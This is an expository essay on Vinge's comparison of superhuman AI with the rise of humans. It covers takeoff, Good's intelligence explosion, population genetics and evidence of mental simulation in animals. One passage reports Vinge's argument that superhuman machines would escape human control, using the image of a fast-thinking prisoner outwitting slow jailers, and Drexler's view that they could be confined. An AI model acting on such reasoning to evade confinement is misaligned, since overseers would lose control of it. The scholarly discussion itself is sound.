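# The rise of humans as a model for a sudden acceleration in intelligence

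## The comparison and what it claims

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans to the arrival of humans among other animals. For most of the history of life, species mostly adapted no faster than their genes could change. Then one species of ape began to alter its tools, food and surroundings within a few lifetimes, and no other large animal could adapt as fast. By this analogy, intelligent machines might one day be to humans roughly what humans now are to chimpanzees or rabbits.

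Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the classic statement of the comparison in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing models of human affairs stop working. He expected superhuman intelligence to bring it about, and the best analogy he could find for what would follow was the evolutionary past.

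Vinge wrote that animals can solve problems and even make inventions, "but often no faster than natural selection can do its work". Natural selection can test a trait such as a thicker coat only on living animals, which survive or die, and in that sense "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can instead try out actions in a rough mental model of the world. Someone who pictures a river crossing going badly can drop the plan without drowning. Vinge thought that by running such "what-if's", people solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". He argued that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would open a regime as new as the human one was.

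Vinge's "thousands of times" is an impression that he did not support with any measurement. When he restated the argument five years later, in an online debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote "several orders of magnitude", which is no more exact. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes the restatement in full. In it, Vinge says that humans run simulations internally "far more so than other animals", which implies that other animals do it too. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from the debate, Hal Finney added that machine simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything a human mind can hold, so speed need not be their only advantage.

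### Selection, learning and culture

Vinge's contrast has two terms, selection and simulation. Biologists and psychologists use several more, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

A population changes by natural selection when individuals with some heritable traits leave more offspring than individuals with others. For example, some birds in a population that eats hard-shelled nuts may hatch with slightly stronger bills than others. If the difference runs in families, and the strong-billed birds eat better and raise more chicks, then after many generations most of the population will have strong bills, although no bird ever changed its own.

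Now suppose one bird drops nuts from the air, some onto mud and some onto rock, and comes to prefer rock because the nuts crack there. The bird has learned by trial and error, which means an individual changes its behaviour based on the results of actions it has actually taken. This might take an afternoon, whereas selection takes centuries. But the bird loses at least a nut with each failed attempt. A bird that could foresee the nut sinking into the mud would keep the nut. Predicting the results of possible actions with a model before acting, whether in a mind or a machine, is called internal simulation.

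What a bird learns or foresees is lost when it dies unless other birds pick it up. Social learning is acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others, as when a young bird watches an older one drop nuts on rock and starts doing the same. Culture is behaviour and knowledge that spread and persist in a group through social learning, such as a nut-dropping habit that spreads through a flock and outlives its inventor. In cumulative culture, each improvement builds on earlier ones until the result exceeds what one individual could invent alone. A water-powered flour mill meets this standard because nobody starting with bare hands and a pile of grain would invent one in a lifetime, whereas any clever bird might discover nut-dropping by itself.

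Learning is a way of adapting that lies between genetic change and foresight. An animal that learns from its mistakes or from its neighbours already adapts faster than selection alone would allow. All such animals must count as exceptions under the word "often" in Vinge's first step.

### Four conclusions in one passage

Vinge drew four conclusions from the comparison, and support for one is not necessarily support for the others. The first is that progress will be much faster than it is now. The second is that the change might come suddenly, "in the blink of an eye", and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterward. The third is that people living before the change cannot foresee its results. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". The fourth is that humans would lose control, because such a machine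 would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

The two ideas people most often confuse are speed and suddenness. Speed is a matter of how one rate compares with another, while suddenness is how abruptly one rate gives way to the other. A strict version of the claim needs a discontinuity, roughly a jump in some named measure far above its earlier trend. Careful philosophical definitions of the singularity separate the two ideas. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for example, lists accelerated growth and a discontinuity in human history as separate components. Human history shows why, because, as Bostrom (2009) points out, tens of thousands of years passed early in the history of the species without much technological accumulation. Only in the last couple of hundred years could a person expect to see significant technological change within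 her own lifetime. Human technology now changes enormously faster than human genes do, but it took a long time to reach that pace. The reverse is also possible, since a population could gain one new ability in a single generation and then go on improving at its old rate.

In discussions of AI, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. In September 1998, as the posts in Finney and colleagues record, Vinge sorted the future into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity. He thought a "very hard takeoff" through finely distributed computing was the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity second, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. In his replies to critics, Vinge called the near-vertical speed-up "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence,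 and said he believed in it mostly by analogy with past progress. He also hoped he was wrong about it, since a slow transition would be much safer. The comparison with humans is therefore most of his argument for suddenness, which is one reason to check it closely. The later debate over AI takeoff is largely about whether the comparison is strong enough to support that conclusion.

The future can be unforeseeable without a sudden change, too. Hanson observed that most thoughtful people would accept that we can hardly picture what our descendants will be like after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that this much change would take only a few years, and without that claim the future is still obscure, but further off.

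A large gap in ability does not make the future wholly unpredictable. Finney tested the analogy on insects, asking whether their built-in model of the world still works when humans are present. To a fair extent it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, while lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. He concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own. The example is stronger than it first looks because the butterfly's rule is older than humans and still worked when they appeared, although it did not help butterflies anticipate insecticide.

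In 1998 Vinge settled on the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter reached a similar middle position by asking what humans living at normal speed could observe of a virtual society that kept speeding up. In Hutter (2012), *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the outsiders at first record events and study them in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later their recording equipment also falls behind, and they can monitor only coarse statistical properties.

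One of Vinge's arguments that humans would lose control of the machines rests on speed. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Another of his arguments concerns competition among humans, and would hold even if the machines thought no faster than people. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

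Intelligence could also conceivably accelerate suddenly without humans losing control. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon but held that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical. In the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that humans have never managed to dominate bacteria, even though bacteria are not intelligent. Vinge accepted the point and thought humans and superhumans could plausibly coexist in the same area. The example offers little reassurance, however, because bacteria survive in vast numbers without deciding anything about their future, and people presumably want more than survival.

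Predicting an outcome is also different from being able to control it. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of Vinge's unforeseeability claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. That is true, but a weak player can still predict the most important thing, that Deep Blue will win, even though knowing this does not help him.

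### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge's comparison is different from I. J. Good's older idea of an "intelligence explosion", though readers often meet the two together and confuse them. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, similarly defines the term as a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems.

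Good's argument depends on a feedback loop in which intelligence produces better designs, which in turn produce more intelligence. The rise of humans had no such loop, or not in that form. People surpassed the other animals without redesigning their brains, which they still cannot do. Writing and arithmetic helped them think, and one might call that a looser kind of feedback, but their brains stayed as evolution had made them. For Vinge's comparison to carry over, machines would need to adapt much faster than people do, but they would not need to improve themselves.

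Vinge did believe in the loop. He quoted Good with approval and saw no reason why progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. But he was adding the loop to the comparison, and either could be right even if the other is wrong. Yudkowsky's essay draws a similar distinction, treating the intelligence explosion and the unforeseeable future as "logically distinct" schools of thought and placing Good in the first and Vinge in the second.

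If self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, so that each better design is harder to find than the last, Good's explosion would stall. That would not weaken the comparison with humans, because their rise did not rely on runaway redesign. For the same reason, the human case is not evidence that an explosion of Good's kind would happen.

The accounts also differ in whether speed or intelligence increases. Hutter separates a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. Vinge's sentence about running simulations "at much higher speeds" describes the first kind of increase, while Good's machine is better at thinking, whatever its pace. Vinge did not believe that speed alone would be enough for the most profound changes, and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever arrive at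 a human insight.

### One head or many

The comparison leaves a serious ambiguity about what gave humans their advantage. Vinge says that humans got ahead by running what-ifs "in our heads", which attributes the advantage to the individual thinker. Many later writers attribute it to culture, the store of knowledge that many people build up over generations and that no single person could have produced.

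Writers can move from one account to the other without noticing. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) attributes humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of human brains, then credits them with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances. Both statements may well be true. But working out how to cross a river and taking part in ten thousand years of boat-building are different abilities, and it is not obvious that the same faculty explains both.

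In 1998, Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. Finney thought this reading too simple, since many factors influence the rate of progress and fast computers could still add to them. That is a fair defence of what computers might do, but it doesn't change the human record Hanson described. Something other than faster thinking has to explain the long acceleration, and accumulated knowledge and the growing number of people adding to it are obvious candidates.

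Another participant, Damien Sullivan, went further, arguing that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. He said that language, money, writing and law already let people form organisations that do things beyond any one person's grasp, and he had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747.

The comparison's implications for machines depend heavily on which account is right. If the decisive step was simulation in a single mind, then a machine that simulates faster and better repeats the step, and one such machine might be enough. If it was cumulative culture, a fast solitary thinker looks more like a brilliant human raised alone in a forest. The important questions would then be whether machines can learn from one another, keep what they learn and build on it, and how quickly. John Clark, in the same debate, expected them to be very good at this.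 In cultural evolution, people can pass on what they have acquired during their lives, and Clark argued that for an AI the line between physical and cultural evolution would disappear, which was why it would change so fast. Hanson replied that this suggested faster change if all else was equal, but that the points at issue were how much faster and whether all else was equal.

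## How natural selection adapts a population, and why it is slow

Vinge's comparison begins with the claim that natural selection is slow, which is true of elephants but not of viruses. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants become more or less common, explains much of this difference in speed.

Selection works like a search. Copying errors and the reshuffling of genes at reproduction keep producing new variants, regardless of which ones would be useful. A run of cold winters, for example, doesn't make a mutation for thick fur any more likely. Selection acts only on a variant's present effects, so it doesn't favor a change that would become useful only after ten further changes.

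Selection can test variants only on living animals, so each test takes a lifetime and often ends in an early death. The results are also noisy. A well-built gazelle may drown before it breeds, and because it carried thousands of variants, its death is very weak evidence about any one of them. It therefore takes many lives over many generations for selection to separate the useful variants from the rest.

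What an animal learns can influence which genes spread, but its genes do not record what it learned, so that learning is usually lost when the animal dies. *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a Biology LibreTexts textbook chapter, opens with the example of Socrates, whose genes may still be around today. The hemlock that killed him destroyed the traits that his genes had produced together with his upbringing, experiences and meals. His particular combination of genes is also gone, because reproduction breaks combinations up.

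### Calculating the pace

Many traits, such as body size or the depth of a bird's bill, vary continuously and depend on many genes. For these the standard tool is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the trait's average among the animals that become parents and its average in the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that offspring reliably inherit. R, the response, is how far the average moves from one generation to the next.

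Suppose a drought kills mostly small-billed birds, and the survivors' bills are on average 1 mm deeper than the population's were before. If heritability (h²) is 0.4, the next generation's bills will be on average 0.4 mm deeper than the population's were before the drought. The other 0.6 mm is not passed on, because it came from things like a good food supply in the nest, which chicks do not inherit. If h² were zero, the drought could kill any number of birds without changing the next generation's bills.

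A different formula describes the spread of a single gene variant. Suppose each copy of the variant raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, so that relative fitness is 1 + s with one copy and 1 + 2s with two. Geneticists call this additive selection. Let p be the variant's share of all the copies of that gene in the population. The odds, p/(1 − p), then grow by a factor of about 1 + s every generation, like money at compound interest. Taking logarithms gives the number of generations t that the variant needs to go from a share of p₀ to a share of p₁:

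t = (1/s) ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

When a variant's frequency rises from 1% to 99%, its odds go from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so with an advantage of 2% (s = 0.02), the rise takes 9.19/0.02, or about 460 generations. With an advantage of 10%, it takes about 92. At 28 years per human generation, that is roughly 12,900 and 2,600 years. So even a variant that gave its carriers 10% more children per copy, a very large advantage, would have needed most of the time since the founding of Rome to spread this far.

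The variant spreads most slowly when it is rare or nearly universal. If s is 0.02, its share rises by about 0.02 percentage points per generation when it is at 1%, and by half a percentage point when it is at 50%. Selection depends on differences between individuals, and there are few such differences when almost everyone carries the same variant.

Textbooks define s differently. Biology LibreTexts uses it for the whole fitness gap between having two copies and having none, so its formula starts with 2/s but gives the same time.

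Starting at 1% also leaves out the time a new variant takes to become that common. By the chapter's approximation, a variant with a 2% advantage per copy that starts as a single copy among 10,000 people would need about 990 generations, or nearly 28,000 years, to become almost universal. This estimate excludes the wait for the mutation to occur. It also assumes that the variant survives while only a few people carry it, when chance often eliminates even useful variants. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, notes that formulas of this kind are inaccurate near frequencies of zero and one, where chance matters most.

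### Lactase persistence

Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after infancy. Many humans keep producing it as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europe and in many African, Middle Eastern and southern Asian populations, it is the most strongly selected single-gene trait to have evolved in the past 10,000 years. It is therefore about the most favourable case for rapid human evolution.

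*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey Smith, Roffet-Salque and colleagues, 2022) tracked the main Eurasian variant for lactase persistence in DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. The earliest carrier found lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC. The paper estimated the variant's overall advantage at 1.1–1.7% per generation. Its estimate for the British Isles was 1–6.3%, but that was based on only nine ancient copies of the variant.

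At 1.1–1.7%, the formula gives about 15,000 to 23,000 years for the variant to go from 1% to 99% of gene copies. Farming reached Europe only about 9,000 years ago, and the variant is still far from universal. It now makes up about 75% of gene copies in the British Isles and 26% in Mediterranean Europe.

Some earlier estimates were much higher. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* used the DNA of living Finns to estimate an advantage of 2.5%, with a range from 0.3% to 19%, and contrasted this with an older estimate of 9–19%. An advantage of 19% would take the variant from a frequency of 1% to 99% in under 1,400 years. Ancient DNA is better evidence because it shows the variant's frequency at successive dates, and it supports the lower estimates.

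However, the formula assumes additive selection, and lactase persistence is dominant, meaning one copy of the variant is enough to digest milk. A dominant variant spreads faster at first and much more slowly later. Suppose people with two copies have a 4% advantage over people with none. If the effect is additive, the variant takes about 230 generations to go from 1% to 50% and another 230 to reach 99%. If it is dominant, the first stretch takes only about 140 generations, but the second takes more than 2,500. By then most of the remaining copies of the old version of the gene are in people who also have one copy of the new variant and can digest milk, so selection removes the old version very slowly.

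This late slowdown matters less than it seems, because the share of people with the ability is well above the variant's frequency. Among about 333,000 white British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, only 6% had no copy of the variant.

Several findings count against the obvious explanation for the variant's spread, which is that milk fed the people who could digest it. Evershed and colleagues analysed fat residues from prehistoric pottery and found that milk use was widespread from the start of farming in Europe, when hardly anyone had the variant. Differences in milk use between regions and periods explained the variant's rise no better than constant selection did. Today 92% of the UK Biobank participants without the variant mainly use ordinary cows' milk, apparently with little harm.

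The team proposes instead that milk was dangerous to people without the variant mainly during famines and outbreaks of disease, when the diarrhoea it caused could kill someone who was already weak. A model in which selection followed fluctuations in population size made the ancient DNA data 689 times more probable than constant selection did, and a model based on settlement density made the data 284 times more probable. Both measures are stand-ins for hunger and infection, so the explanation is not settled. If it is right, the ability to digest milk spread among Europeans over thousands of years because people without the variant died somewhat more often during famines and outbreaks of disease.

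### When the environment keeps changing

This section has so far described adaptation to a fixed environment. If the climate warms steadily, however, the best body size or egg-laying date changes every generation. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande (1993) and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch (1995) modeled what happens to a population when the optimum keeps moving. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews these models.

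At first the population is well adapted, so selection for change is weak and the population falls behind the moving optimum. As the gap widens, selection becomes stronger and evolution speeds up. Eventually the population evolves as fast as the optimum moves, staying a constant distance behind it. Whether it survives depends on that distance. If the animals are so poorly adapted that they leave, on average, less than one surviving offspring each, the population shrinks. A smaller population loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further. By this stage even the best-adapted individuals do badly, and extinction usually follows quickly.

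The critical rate of environmental change is the fastest change a population can follow without shrinking. It rises in proportion to the genetic variance in the trait, and with the square root of the population's maximum growth rate. Selection that is too weak lowers the critical rate. If having a trait slightly off its best value barely reduces an animal's survival or reproduction, the population has to fall far behind the changing environment before selection is strong enough to make it keep pace.

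With realistic numbers, the critical rate is about 0.1 standard deviations of the trait per generation, or less. Adult human height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so for height this would be about 7 mm per generation, or less. Kopp and Matuszewski treat the figure as a rule of thumb that large populations with high heritability can exceed. A later study, *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, also arrives at low limits and finds that field data agree with them.

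The limit applies per generation, so species with shorter generations can change faster in calendar time. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation, a shift of one standard deviation takes ten generations, which is a few months for fruit flies and 280 years for humans.

Animals can ease the problem by adjusting within their own lifetimes, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Great tits, for example, lay earlier in warm springs, which helps their chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. Learning can have a similar effect. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) added plasticity to the model. If being plastic barely reduces survival and reproduction, it raises the critical rate, because genes have to change only enough to cover what individuals can't adjust to. Plasticity may still not be enough. Kopp and Matuszewski describe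 a study of Dutch great tits which found that even mild climate change would push the birds close to their limit.

Chevin and colleagues warned that people may be changing environments faster than other species can adjust. This supports part of Vinge's comparison. When people remake the surroundings of a long-lived species within a few lifetimes, it may not evolve fast enough to keep up.

### Fast evolution in the wild

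Selection can be fast, most clearly in viruses. Biology LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a virus related to HIV. Researchers began treating the animal with an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection, and the amount of virus in its blood fell and then rebounded. A mutation for drug resistance was undetectable in week 13 but had completely replaced the original version by week 20.

This virus has a generation time of about one day, so those seven weeks were about 50 generations, which in humans would take 1,400 years. Selection was also very strong. If there was one copy of the mutation among 150,000 viruses when treatment started, its rise to 65% by week 16 implies that resistant viruses left about 1.6 times as many descendants per day as the others. Selection is as blind here as it is in elephants, but the virus's generations are far shorter and its population is huge, so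 many more mutations are tested in the same time.

Larger organisms can also adapt quickly. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists populations that adapted to metals in the soil, new predators, severe drought and herbicides within 5–20 generations, but notes that such adaptation "is not guaranteed".

These populations often have a head start from standing variation, which is genetic variation that exists before it becomes useful. Marine sticklebacks, small fish with bony armour plates, have repeatedly lost much of their armour after colonising freshwater lakes. A low-armour variant already exists at very low frequency in the sea, so the lake fish did not have to wait for a new mutation. In an experiment that the LibreTexts chapter describes, researchers released young fish carrying both versions of the gene into four freshwater ponds. Fish with two copies of the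 full-armour version made up 55% of the juveniles but only 21% of the adults. The low-armour variant's share of gene copies rose from about a third to just over half within one lifetime. But fish with one copy of each version did best, so the variant could not have kept rising at that pace.

The most famous example of rapid evolution in a wild animal is Darwin's finches in the Galápagos, which Peter and Rosemary Grant studied for decades. During a drought, average beak size increased by 0.66 standard deviations, more than six times the rule-of-thumb limit. But as Kopp and Matuszewski point out, 85% of the birds died. No population could keep evolving at that rate. A population of 1,000 that lost 85% of its birds three times, without recovering in between, would be down to three. Selection may also reverse when the weather does, and biologists generally measure faster evolution over a few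 generations than over many, partly because such reversals cancel out.

Single episodes like this can mislead, so populations that biologists have followed for many years provide better evidence. Bonnet, Morrissey, de Villemereuil and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, analysed long-term records from 19 populations of wild birds and mammals. They estimated the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which measures how much inherited differences contribute to some animals leaving more offspring than others. In theory, this variance equals the proportion by which selection raises average fitness each generation, so a variance of 0.1 would mean a 10% increase per generation if nothing else changed.

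The variance differed between populations but was often substantial, averaging twice the earlier estimates. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that selection could partly offset the harm from current environmental change. This is serious evidence against the view that wild vertebrates hardly evolve on human timescales.

But this does not show that their traits are changing quickly in any particular direction. Some of the gain in fitness may only make up for worse weather, new diseases or better-adapted competitors. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) describes a "stasis paradox" in which wild vertebrates often fail to change even though selection acts on heritable traits. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*, a study of wild baboons in Kenya, also predicted faster evolution than the researchers saw. Environmental effects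 may have hidden the genetic change, or the animals' social lives may have inflated the estimate. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of records on common terns and found effectively zero genetic variance in fitness, although with a lot of uncertainty.

The speed of selection therefore depends on how long a generation lasts, how much useful variation the population already has, and how large a change it needs. Making an existing beak somewhat deeper can take a few generations, because many birds already carry genes for deeper beaks. Building a new organ may require a long series of mutations, each of which has to arise by chance, survive while it is rare, and help its carriers before the later ones exist. Large mammals accumulate such mutations slowly because they breed slowly and usually live in much smaller populations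 than microbes or insects do. Vinge's premise holds well for large mammals, including the chimpanzees in his comparison, but not for the virus in the macaque, which became resistant to a drug in less time than chemists would need to develop another.

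## Trying out actions in the mind

Elephants evolve slowly, but a single elephant can change its behavior many times in its life. In Vinge's comparison, humans pulled ahead through one way of changing behavior, which was to simulate actions in their minds.

Two people stuck on a landing with a sofa will probably try out some moves in their minds. One of them has a rough idea of the sofa's shape and the width of the stairs, which is her model. She thinks of standing the sofa on end, pictures the top hitting the ceiling, and decides against it. Then she thinks of another move or starts lifting. Internal simulation therefore has five steps: hold a model, propose an action, predict its result, judge the result, and then act or propose again. Any step can go wrong. She may have misjudged the ceiling, or she may never think of the move that would work. She may also correctly predict that a move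 will tear the wallpaper but disregard the damage because the wallpaper isn't hers.

### From Craik to Dennett

Philosophers and psychologists described this process long before Vinge did. *What are mental models?* credits the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1896 that people reason by forming a diagram of a situation and making "mental experiments" on it. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik turned the idea into a theory of how brains work.

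Craik thought that a reasoner translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. He used "model" to mean any physical system that works the same way as the thing it imitates, in the respects that matter at the moment. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that looks nothing like the sea but uses pulleys and levers to combine several oscillations and give the height of the tide. Craik suspected that nerve cells model the world in much the same sense. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out alternatives without acting on them and react to situations before they arise, much as the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank because building trial liners would have been far too expensive. He thought animals other than humans did this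 too, in a more restricted way. He also warned that every model breaks down at some point because it differs from what it imitates.

Craik said less about where the proposed actions come from. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) that they come from something like natural selection. The mind produces ideas "blindly", without knowing beforehand which will work, and keeps the ones that pass an inner test. A chapter of *Without Miracles* sums up Campbell's view of thought as "substitute trial and error".

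Gabora (2013) objects that ideas do not compete the way animals do. Animals in the same generation face roughly the same conditions, so selection can favour some over others. When Picasso was sketching for *Guernica*, each sketch changed what he wanted from the next, so the sketches never formed a generation to select from. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not weaken the claim that thinking is fast. Once the woman on the landing has pictured the sofa hitting the ceiling, she can rule out every plan that involves standing it upright. This does not happen in natural selection, because the death of one gazelle does not affect which mutation occurs next.

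The philosopher Karl Popper remarked that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", as worded in Dennett (1994). That paper, *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, places the remark in a scheme of four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures cannot adjust their behaviour, so only natural selection adapts them. Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that work. Dennett thought this a good ability as long as an early mistake doesn't kill the creature. Popperian creatures discard the worst options in their heads before trying anything. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools and words that others have designed. Gregory pointed out that a pair of scissors makes its owner cleverer, because someone else has already solved the problem of how to cut.

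Dennett also asked how a Popperian creature could know which options to discard. He argued that, barring magic, its "inner environment" must hold a lot of information about the outer one. Some slower process must have gathered that information, whether natural selection among the creature's ancestors, its own past mistakes, or learning from others. A person who knows nothing about ice cannot foresee slipping on it just by thinking faster.

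Real animals do not fit neatly into the four types. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, called all four types caricatures and described animals in between. For example, a rat that falls ill after eating a new food will avoid the taste from then on. It needs only one bad experience to learn this, and it doesn't have to imagine being ill. Dennett described the aversion as a simple substitute for a model that involves more understanding.

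In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) argues that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian animals too broadly. In some passages, an animal qualifies if it uses any information to filter the new behaviours it tries, and fish do this. Godfrey-Smith requires the animal to assess the likely consequences of an action internally. People can do this, and he thinks some mammals and birds might. He also argues that social learning could evolve before internal simulation, since social learning is more widespread.

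### Learning from real attempts

Vinge goes almost straight from natural selection to what-ifs in the head and hardly mentions trial-and-error learning, which is common and probably very old. Godfrey-Smith draws on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, which found reports of trial-and-error learning in bees, crabs and crickets, but none in spiders or in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose hermaphrodites have 302 neurons. Spiders and *C. elegans* can both learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. But if an animal with only that ability pressed a lever and got food, it would expect food whenever the lever moved and have no reason to press it again. The patchy pattern suggests that trial-and-error learning evolved several times, although a missing report may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment.

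Trial-and-error learning can also be "thousands of times faster" than natural selection, the speedup Vinge describes for humans. For an insect that breeds once a year, the 92 generations that a gene variant with a 10% advantage needs to spread would take 92 years. An insect that learns an equally useful habit in a day has adapted more than 30,000 times faster, without imagining anything. So beating natural selection by a factor of thousands does not set humans apart. If internal simulation gave humans their advantage, it must have beaten trial-and-error learning as well.

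Researchers who study decision-making draw a closely related distinction between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after each attempt:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the action's score, r is the reward the action just brought, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the score changes. In the simplest form of trial-and-error learning, which is model-free, the learner knows that pressing the lever is good but not what the lever does. Internal simulation is model-based. A model-based learner knows that the lever delivers pellets and works out how good pressing is from what pellets are worth now.

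Model-free and model-based learners behave differently when a reward loses its value. Suppose pressing has a score of 1, α is 0.1, and pellets suddenly become worthless. A model-free learner has to press seven more times before the score drops below a half, while a model-based learner can stop at once.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for pellets and then, away from the lever, made them ill after eating pellets. When these rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, they pressed it less than rats whose illness had not been paired with pellets. They had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately. In a follow-up, Adams (1982) found that rats with much longer training kept pressing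 anyway. One animal can evidently use both methods and fall back on habit when an action becomes routine. But the rats needed to look only one step ahead, far less than planning how to cross a river requires.

### What imagined trials save

A made-up example shows when simulation beats real attempts, and by how much. Suppose an animal has 100 options, of which exactly one works, and can try one a day. In the worst case, it fails 99 times and succeeds on day 100. If each failure carries a 1% risk of death, its chance of surviving that long is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. If the working option is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, the search takes about 50 days on average, and the animal has about a 63% chance of surviving it.

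Now suppose the animal can imagine each option in ten seconds. It can get through all 100 in under 17 minutes without risking anything. That is 8,640 times faster than 100 days of real trials, which sounds a lot like Vinge's figure. But the animal still needs a day to carry out the option it picks, so even a perfect model only cuts the average time from 50 days to one.

A less accurate model saves much less time. Suppose the animal's model judges each option correctly 90% of the time. It will wrongly approve about ten of the 99 useless options and has a 10% chance of rejecting the one that works. The animal tries the approved options first. If the working option is among them, the animal finds it after about six days on average. If not, the animal wastes ten days on the approved options before returning to the rejected ones, and takes about 55 days in all. Overall, it averages 11 days and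 survives about 92% of the time. That is still a large improvement, but the search is now less than five times as fast as plain trial and error, rather than thousands of times as fast. Imagining each option in a hundredth of a second would barely change this, because real attempts take up nearly all the remaining time.

If the model is no better than a coin toss, the average returns to 50 days. Running a bad model again does not help, since it will usually make the same mistake. To correct the model, the animal needs to find out what really happens, which requires real attempts.

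### What other animals can do

Clever behaviour is poor evidence of internal simulation. Beavers build dams that look carefully planned, but Dennett describes a 1974 study in which they plastered mud on loudspeakers playing recordings of running water. Better evidence comes from experiments that record an animal's brain activity before it acts, or that put it in a situation where habit would lead to the wrong action.

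Rats provide the best evidence from inside the brain. Their hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. For *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded these cells while rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 possible food locations. The rats returned to one regular "home" location between searches elsewhere. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path there from where it stood, and this path tended to match the one it then took. *Wandering tales* stresses that the rats could do this from randomly chosen places, along routes they had not travelled before.

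*Is there a pilot in the brain?* says that place cells replay an earlier experience in only about 50–100 milliseconds. A rat could therefore mentally run through many routes in a short pause. Johnson and Redish (2007) found something similar at a fork in a maze, where the cells' activity swept ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other.

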